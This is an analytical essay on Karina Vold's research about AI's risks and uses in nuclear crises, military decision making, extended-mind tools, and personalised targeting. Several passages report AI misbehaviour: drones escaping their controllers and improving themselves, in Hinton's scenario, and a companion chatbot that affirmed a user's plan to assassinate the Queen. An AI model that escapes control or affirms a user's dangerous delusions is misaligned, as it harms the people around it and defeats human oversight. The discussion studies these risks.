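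The technology could be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible may behave as if they were. In the example, it would act on the belief that it had a 34% chance of keeping one hidden, when the true chance was 99.99%.

Erskine and Miller think that AI is unlikely to make nuclear forces vulnerable to a disarming strike in the foreseeable future, but that growing uncertainty could still destabilise a crisis. They also mention dangers to mobile missiles on land and cyberattacks on the systems that command a launch. Although they are impatient with warnings about future superintelligence, they believe nuclear weapons are the one area where present-day AI might contribute to an existential threat.

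In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This guards against a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, but not against the submarine scenario, in which frightened people make the decision.

### Malicious users and autonomous weapons

Racing and failed deterrence can lead to disaster without anyone wanting it, but Vold and Harris also consider deliberate misuse. People might use AI to hack computer systems, spread false information or attack with drones, though nearly all such harm would fall far short of extinction. As a more extreme case, they imagine someone ordering an AI system to remove the oxygen from the air, launch a country's entire nuclear arsenal or invent a deadly airborne virus.

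They call these risks indirect because AI would be one link in the causal chain, perhaps a distant one. But Russell's ocean example, in which AI removes the oxygen, would be a direct risk by their own definition. They now seem to be asking how close AI is to the deaths in the causal chain, which is a separate question from how the deaths occur.

Lethal autonomous weapons can locate, select and attack targets without human intervention. Much of the ethical debate about them concerns human dignity, the protection of civilians, and who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Vold and Harris take these concerns seriously but ask whether the weapons could also threaten humanity's survival. By making war cheaper, they might turn more disputes into fighting. For that fighting to cause extinction, it would probably first have to cause political disruption, state collapse and mass killing.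 Even the belief that an enemy had such weapons could make a crisis worse.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described a more dramatic possibility, in which armed drones somehow learn to operate without their controllers and destroy humanity. For Vold and Harris, the type of risk depends on how this happens. It is malicious use if someone hacked the drones, and lost control if the drones malfunctioned and began to improve themselves. Either way, the weapons make an existing route to extinction more dangerous rather than adding a new one. The more weaponry an automated system controls, the more attractive it is to attackers and the more damage an accident can do.

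Vold and Harris conclude that weaponisation is not distinctive of AI, since people can turn many technologies into weapons. That is a fair reason for a chapter on AI to spend less time on it, but not a reason to worry about it less. Because the danger is familiar, people already have some experience of arms control, although inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a computer program will do.

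### Does an indirect route make the risk smaller?

An indirect risk can be less likely to cause extinction if "indirect" means that survivors have a chance to adapt, but not if it means only that AI is far removed from the deaths. Adding steps makes any particular chain of events less likely, but a nuclear crisis can start in many ways, and AI would only have to make some of them more likely. The missiles and the distrust between the states that own them already exist.

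A long causal chain makes AI's part harder to trace. Suppose a war began because a government mistakenly believed that its submarines were exposed. Investigators might find no AI system that had malfunctioned, and perhaps none that could have located the submarines. A developer testing its models for dangerous behaviour would have had no warning either.

### Vold on AI in the war room

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. They broadly agree that humanitarian law applies and that humans must remain responsible for the use of force, as CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recounts. But Erskine and Miller observe that these discussions have mostly ignored systems that might advise leaders on whether to go to war. Vold has written two articles on that subject, and the Australian National University's *AI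 Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making Policy Report* (2025) lists her as a participant in a wider project on it.

Vold's 2024 article, *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, argues that AI could improve decision makers' memory, planning and ability to model other minds, and that those who used it successfully would gain a strategic advantage. Vold also warns against relying on it too much.

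The later article, *Augmenting military decision making with artificial intelligence*, appears in a special issue that Erskine and Miller introduced in January 2026, though their reference list dates the article to 2025. Vold asks how senior commanders reach the judgements that political leaders rely on, and how AI might help those commanders. She limits herself to non-autonomous AI, which supports human decision makers without replacing them. Her proposals draw on her earlier work on AI extenders, which are tools closely coupled with a person's own thinking.

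Vold concentrates on intuition, the trained ability to see quickly what matters in a complicated situation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended checking intuitive judgements with formal procedures or algorithms. Vold thinks commanders can't do without intuition when time is short, and would use AI to sharpen it. She suggests three kinds of help:

- **Fewer courses of action.** A system could weigh terrain, weather, the condition of both forces and the likely effects on civilians, then rank the possible plans so that staff need develop only the most promising.
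- **Better mental models.** Commanders carry a simplified picture of the situation in their heads. AI could compare manoeuvres, look for signs of deception and produce diagrams that improve the picture.
- **Monitoring of fatigue.** A watch or ring could warn commanders about stress and lack of sleep that they hadn't noticed. Vold wants its use to be voluntary, because the device would collect intimate data.

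She explicitly does not recommend that armed forces deploy any of this. She wants to find out whether it has benefits to weigh against the well-known risks, and she leaves the weighing to her readers. A reader could agree that all three proposals are useful and still oppose them.

The proposals suit planning an operation better than deciding to start a war. Vold says good intuition takes long practice where it is safe to fail, and few commanders have had much practice at starting wars. She also argues that much of the necessary data is already available. That is true of maps and weather, but an enemy's intentions are far harder to measure and may matter most. A ranked list of military options might also draw attention away from the option of not fighting.

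### Deference, lost skill and groupthink

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. Vold acknowledges it, but it is a particular problem for her proposals, because a ranking of plans is most useful when a commander has no time to work through them all, and therefore the least time to check the ranking. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that stress may affect the biases people bring to such systems. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use them.

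Erskine and Miller fear that people will defer to AI more as it comes to seem more human. They say language models only predict the next symbol and cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the theorems AI proved in 2026. But more capable models wouldn't remove the problem, because people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right and so may be unprepared when it is wrong.

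Regular use could also weaken the skills that Vold hopes to strengthen. Officers learn to judge plans partly by comparing them, and they get less practice if a machine does the comparing. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, extends the objection to moral judgement. In Erskine and Miller's summary, he thinks reliance on these systems would stop leaders from developing a "tragic sensibility" and the wisdom to ask the right questions about war. This objection would apply even to a tool that corrected all of a commander's factual mistakes.

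Groupthink, in which the wish to agree suppresses doubts, is a problem for whole organisations. An officer might challenge a colleague's opinion but hesitate to challenge a ranking that the rest of the room had accepted. If several agencies relied on the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation when it was one judgement repeated. Erskine and Miller also foresee the opposite problem. If each of the 18 US intelligence organisations used its own system, a president might receive conflicting recommendations in the middle of a crisis, which would be confusing but would at least reveal the disagreement.

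Armed forces are experimenting with such tools before anyone knows much about how they affect their users. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and warns against relying too heavily on what can be quantified. The US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) say in *AI Command and Staff* that its true impact on human thinking is unexplored.

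### Would faster, better-informed leaders be safer?

Vold and Harris's chapter describes how AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers, and Vold's later articles describe how it could help leaders think. None of these works discusses whether that help would reduce or increase the instability.

Better information would help with false beliefs, but its effect on a crisis depends on what leaders learn. Information that reassures them about their own security tends to calm a crisis. A government that learned its submarines were still well hidden, for example, would have less reason to escalate. A government that understood a rival's fears might also avoid provoking it. But information that exposes a rival's deterrent, such as the location of its submarines, could make a first strike tempting.

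Speed is more worrying. If AI finished the staff work in an hour instead of a day, leaders could spend the time they saved on deliberation or diplomacy, but only if they didn't expect the enemy to attack in the meantime. Once both sides had fast systems, each might feel obliged to decide quickly, and human oversight would suffer.

The 2024 article makes this competition easier to imagine, because the strategic advantage it describes for successful users would also give their rivals a reason to adopt the same tools quickly. Of Vold's later proposals, monitoring fatigue seems the least likely to cause such a rush. Rivals have little reason to fear a well-rested commander, and a warning about exhaustion might persuade a leader to delay a decision until morning. Ranking courses of action carries more risk because its main attraction is speed. Faster advice would probably make the instability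 worse unless rival states could agree to keep some time for deliberation.

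## What could AI do to the people who think with it?

Vold's proposals for commanders depend on the assumption that a tool can improve someone's judgement and still leave it that person's own. Since at least 2015, she has defended the idea behind this assumption, which is that tools can be parts of a mind. If they can, a good tool makes its user a better thinker, and losing it is closer to an injury than an inconvenience. This matters more with AI because it can do far more of the thinking than older tools could, and because somebody other than the user usually controls it.

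### Otto's notebook

The best-known defence of the extended mind thesis is *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call the turning "thought" only when it happens in the head. Their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head.

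Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He could lose the notebook, but sleep and drunkenness interrupt access to what is stored in the brain too, and a resource only has to be generally available when its owner needs it.

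Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses a cause of thinking with a part of it. Thinking depends on blood circulation, but circulation isn't part of thinking. The rival "embedded" view holds that people rely heavily on their surroundings but the mind stays in the brain. Clark replies that his critics need a principled reason for drawing the line there. Adams and Aizawa's reason is that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas words on a page get their meaning from people.

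Vold (2018) points out in *Overcoming Deadlock* that Otto could use his partner's memory instead of a notebook, and that his partner's brain would pass that test. So the test doesn't confine Otto's mind to his skull. But it still excludes the notebook, and it would exclude an AI system if machines have no meaning of their own.

### Reasons for accepting the thesis

Vold considers the dispute over which view is accurate a stalemate and compares the two on other grounds. The extended view explains Otto's walk more simply: he wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. The embedded explanation also requires a belief about what is in his notebook.

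She also describes people with Alzheimer's in St. Louis who were living alone and coping, although their test scores suggested that they needed full-time hospital care. They had filled their homes with labels, captioned photographs and notes about what to do next. The tests had measured only what they could remember without such help. On the extended view, taking these people out of their homes is comparable to inflicting brain damage.

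Vold also imagines Dana, a woman with a learning disability who makes complex decisions as well as anyone if she can draw a diagram of the options. Vold argues that on the embedded view, some of the credit must go to the diagram and Dana must be considered less capable, while on the extended view the decision is her own achievement.

The case from St. Louis is weaker than Vold suggests, since the embedded view also predicts that people will cope worse without the props they depend on. The philosopher Neil Levy, on whose ethical arguments she draws, concedes that the embedded view can protect such props equally well. Dana's case is harder for the embedded view to handle. But the reasoning that gives Dana full credit might also give full credit to a student whose chatbot planned an essay, and most teachers would want to know how much of the planning the student controlled.

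### Could consciousness extend too?

Clark and Chalmers don't extend their argument to conscious experience. They suggest that consciousness needs faster and richer connections than the brain has with anything outside it. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, replies that computers already perform more operations per second than brains, and that information from the outside world reaches us quickly enough to change our experience in real time. She also asks why speed should matter only for consciousness, when a driver's unconscious skills also have to work quickly. She asks Clark for a principled reason to confine consciousness to the skull, as he had asked for one to confine beliefs there.

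She then imagines the "iCog", a device worn on the ear and wired to the brain, which takes over the work of failing neurons. It could even be made of living neurons, in which case its speed would be no objection. The iCog makes extended consciousness conceivable, which Chalmers had already allowed, but it doesn't show that any existing device extends consciousness.

Vold's everyday example is a pair of glasses, which changes how the world looks to the wearer. Glasses do this by changing the light that enters the eye, and therefore what happens in the brain, so an opponent can still place the whole experience in the brain. Her argument is also conditional, so someone who finds extended consciousness absurd could accept the argument and give up the parity principle. Vold returned to the subject in *Can Consciousness Extend?* (2020), where she also considers octopuses, which have distributed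 nervous systems, and collectives of bees.

### From notebooks to AI extenders

A notebook only stores information. *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, is about tools that do some of the thinking themselves. It defines a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual tool that works so closely with a person's thinking that removing it leaves them no better off than before they had it, and possibly worse off. An AI extender is one that uses AI to provide its benefit. Drugs that sharpen concentration don't count because they act inside the brain, and lessons don't count because the pupil keeps what she has learned.

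AI can also replace a person, work alongside one or teach one. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to show how most of these differ. A program that translates a whole novel by itself replaces the translator. Someone who studies the translation and picks up an elegant way to handle a phrase has learned from the program and can translate that phrase without it. Extension begins when a person uses the program regularly and interactively, learns where it fails and corrects its mistakes. With only a little knowledge of the languages, she may then translate better than she or the program could alone. By contrast, when a person works alongside an AI system, each does a separate share of the work, and the system isn't designed to change how the person thinks.

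The definition is a little too strict. A translator who learned a few phrases while using the program would keep some of the benefit after losing it, so the program wouldn't qualify. The definition also tests whether she depends on the program. The embedded view accepts that she does, so passing the test cannot show that the program is part of her mind.

In a later chapter, *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo admit that the parity principle suits AI badly, because machine learning probably processes information quite differently from a brain. They rely instead on the idea that the brain and an outside tool can contribute to the same mental task in different ways. The test is then how closely the two work together, including how much the person relies on the tool, trusts it and has made it her own.

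Unlike a notebook, an AI extender can learn about its user. It might detect that someone tends to use a certain word before making a good argument, and suggest that word to prompt more good arguments. Vold and Hernández-Orallo think such tools are in some respects more like other people than like notebooks. They imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's, whose glasses recognise her relatives' faces and warn her of hazards at home. The glasses are always available and do work that once required a companion. But Helen may have no idea what her glasses have inferred about her, whereas Otto wrote his notebook himself.

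### When a tool takes away more than it gave

The words "or more" in the definition allow for atrophy, the weakening of a skill that someone no longer practises. Suppose a woman scores 60 on a test of some skill, and 85 with an AI extender. When she loses the extender a year later, she scores 50. Losing it lowered her score by 35 points, more than the 25 it had added, so she is 10 points worse off than when she started.

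She may still be better off overall. If she has the tool for a fraction *p* of her work, her average score is 85*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is above 60 whenever *p* is more than about 0.29. A translator might be happy with that, but a surgeon might not, because the tool could fail in the middle of an operation.

There is still little evidence that AI has this effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop suggests lost skill, but the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

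Research on older technology suggests the opposite. An analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because people with healthier minds use more technology. Calculators tended to improve schoolchildren's mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether generative AI will be different, since it can compose arguments in addition to doing calculations.

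### The loophole in rules about autonomous machines

Hernández-Orallo and Vold sort the ethical issues into five groups:

- Atrophy and safety, including what happens to users when a tool suddenly fails.
- Moral status and personal identity. If a tool is part of someone's mind, nobody should interfere with it without permission, or remove it because she can no longer pay.
- Responsibility and trust. When a doctor using a diagnostic system makes a mistake, the manufacturer may try to put all the blame on the doctor.
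- Interference and control, since a tool that monitors its user in order to help her could also manipulate her.
- Education and assessment, such as whether students should take exams with their extenders or without them.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn regulators that if the law bars an autonomous system from doing a job, a company could evade the rule by hiring a person to do the job with the same system's help. On paper the person would be making the decisions, even if he approved whatever the machine recommended, and he could also take the blame. They call people in this position extended "zombies". Their example of a rule that could be evaded this way is a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban would also miss the non-autonomous systems that Vold later proposed for commanders, who could approve the machine's recommendations in much the same way because of automation bias.

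They recommend that certification cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in normal use. This would expose dangerous dependence but might not reveal whether the person or the system was making the decisions. A regulator could count how often people overrule the system, but a low number might mean either that people weren't paying attention or that the system was very good.

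### Personalised targeting and the case for privacy

Companies can influence people's thinking without giving them an extender. Vold and Whittlestone (2019), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting*, examine how personal data is used to decide which messages people see, and where and when. Much of this data is inferred rather than disclosed. Researchers have predicted people's age and gender from their web browsing, and their religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation from what they "liked" on Facebook.

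Vold and Whittlestone define autonomy as a person's ability to reflect and decide freely about her values and actions, and to act on those decisions. Open persuasion is compatible with autonomy because it appeals to her judgement. Manipulation is hidden and makes it harder for her to act on her own reasons. For example, a political campaign could tell one voter that a candidate supports gun control and tell another that the candidate opposes it, without either voter knowing that the other had received a different message.

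Vold and Whittlestone argue that protecting privacy involves looking at how companies later use information as well as how they collect it, which is often the focus of debates about data ethics. Someone may willingly reveal what music she likes without expecting a company to infer that she is depressed and choose its advertisements accordingly. The law may not even class her music preferences as personal data.

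They propose five considerations for judging whether targeting is acceptable: whether it serves the person's own interests, whether she knows about it, whether she has consented, whether it gives her a fair picture of the facts and her options, and whether it avoids exploiting sensitive information. They suggest judging fairness by asking what she would have seen if the company had known nothing about her. This test works reasonably well for a news feed but is less helpful for a chatbot answering a question about her marriage, because any useful answer would have to draw on what she had told it.

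In 2019 there was no direct evidence that tailoring messages to voters' personalities changed how they voted. Whittlestone, Vold and Alexandrova, in *The potential harms of online targeting*, a submission to a British advisory body, found a strong theoretical case that targeting can undermine autonomy but much less empirical evidence, and said it was unclear what such evidence would look like. It is hard to identify because people who have been manipulated may sincerely describe the choice as their own.

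### Trust, responsibility and shared delusions

Otto trusts his notebook automatically, but Margondai and colleagues argue that people shouldn't trust AI this way. A careful user of a language model therefore fails one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind and is only consulting the model. Margondai and colleagues prefer the concept of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic trust. Vold and Hernández-Orallo treat trust as a matter of degree, which oddly implies that, other things being equal, a gullible user's mind extends further into the machine than a careful user's. Perhaps automatic trust was always a poor test, since people sometimes doubt their own memories.

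Extenders also complicate moral responsibility. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes six imaginary users, three of whom become more capable of moral action and three less. Riku can't recognise other people's emotions until he gets a helmet that detects them. He can then notice when he has upset someone, and others can reasonably hold him responsible for how he responds. Reko lets an assistant plan his days until he no longer feels that he is making his own choices. Both men are closely coupled with their devices, but it seems natural to count Riku's helmet as part of him and to see Reko's assistant as interfering with him, so close coupling can't settle who is responsible.

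Telakivi and colleagues also report an argument that the main questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether a tool is part of the mind or only affects it. If so, Vold's ethical reasons for preferring the extended view are much weaker, but her practical warnings would still hold because they don't depend on that view being right.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) applies similar ideas to false beliefs. She imagines a modern Otto who asks a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The chatbot lists a museum that doesn't exist, and a generated photograph of him there might give him a false memory of visiting it. If the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, its error is a fault in his memory as well as bad information.

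Osler's real example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with a companion chatbot, whose replies affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin. An assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis. Unlike a notebook, the chatbot could agree with his plans as well as record them. Osler argues that it helped Chail develop his delusion and gave him the sense that someone else shared it. Chail might have acted without the chatbot, so we can't tell from this case how much difference it made.

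### "Replacing us as thinkers"

In the Schmidt Sciences profile, Vold worries that people will lose access to advanced knowledge and warns of the "catastrophic potential" of AI "replacing us as thinkers". She wants strategies that would let humans keep pace with machines. Her work with Hernández-Orallo suggests this might be difficult because, as AI becomes more powerful, people may be unable to absorb many of the concepts it creates, even if researchers get much better at explaining what it does.

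Vold's own view of the mind implies that people can use AI to think without thinking less. A mathematician who directs an AI system and checks its work may be thinking with a larger mind. Vold's warning applies more clearly when people stop directing the work or can no longer judge the results.

Vold does not appear to have published an argument that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. It would count as one under Bostrom's broader definition only if it permanently and drastically reduced humanity's potential. Atrophy in one generation need not be permanent, because children can learn skills their parents have lost, as long as there are still teachers, books or machines to teach them. Technology might even advance faster if machines did most of the research.

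The loss of moral potential is a more serious possibility. If people let machines decide what was worth wanting, they might eventually lose the ability to notice that the machines were wrong, or to see any reason to take the decision back. If that loss were permanent, it could block moral progress much as a machine that locked in today's values would, and it would plausibly meet Bostrom's definition.
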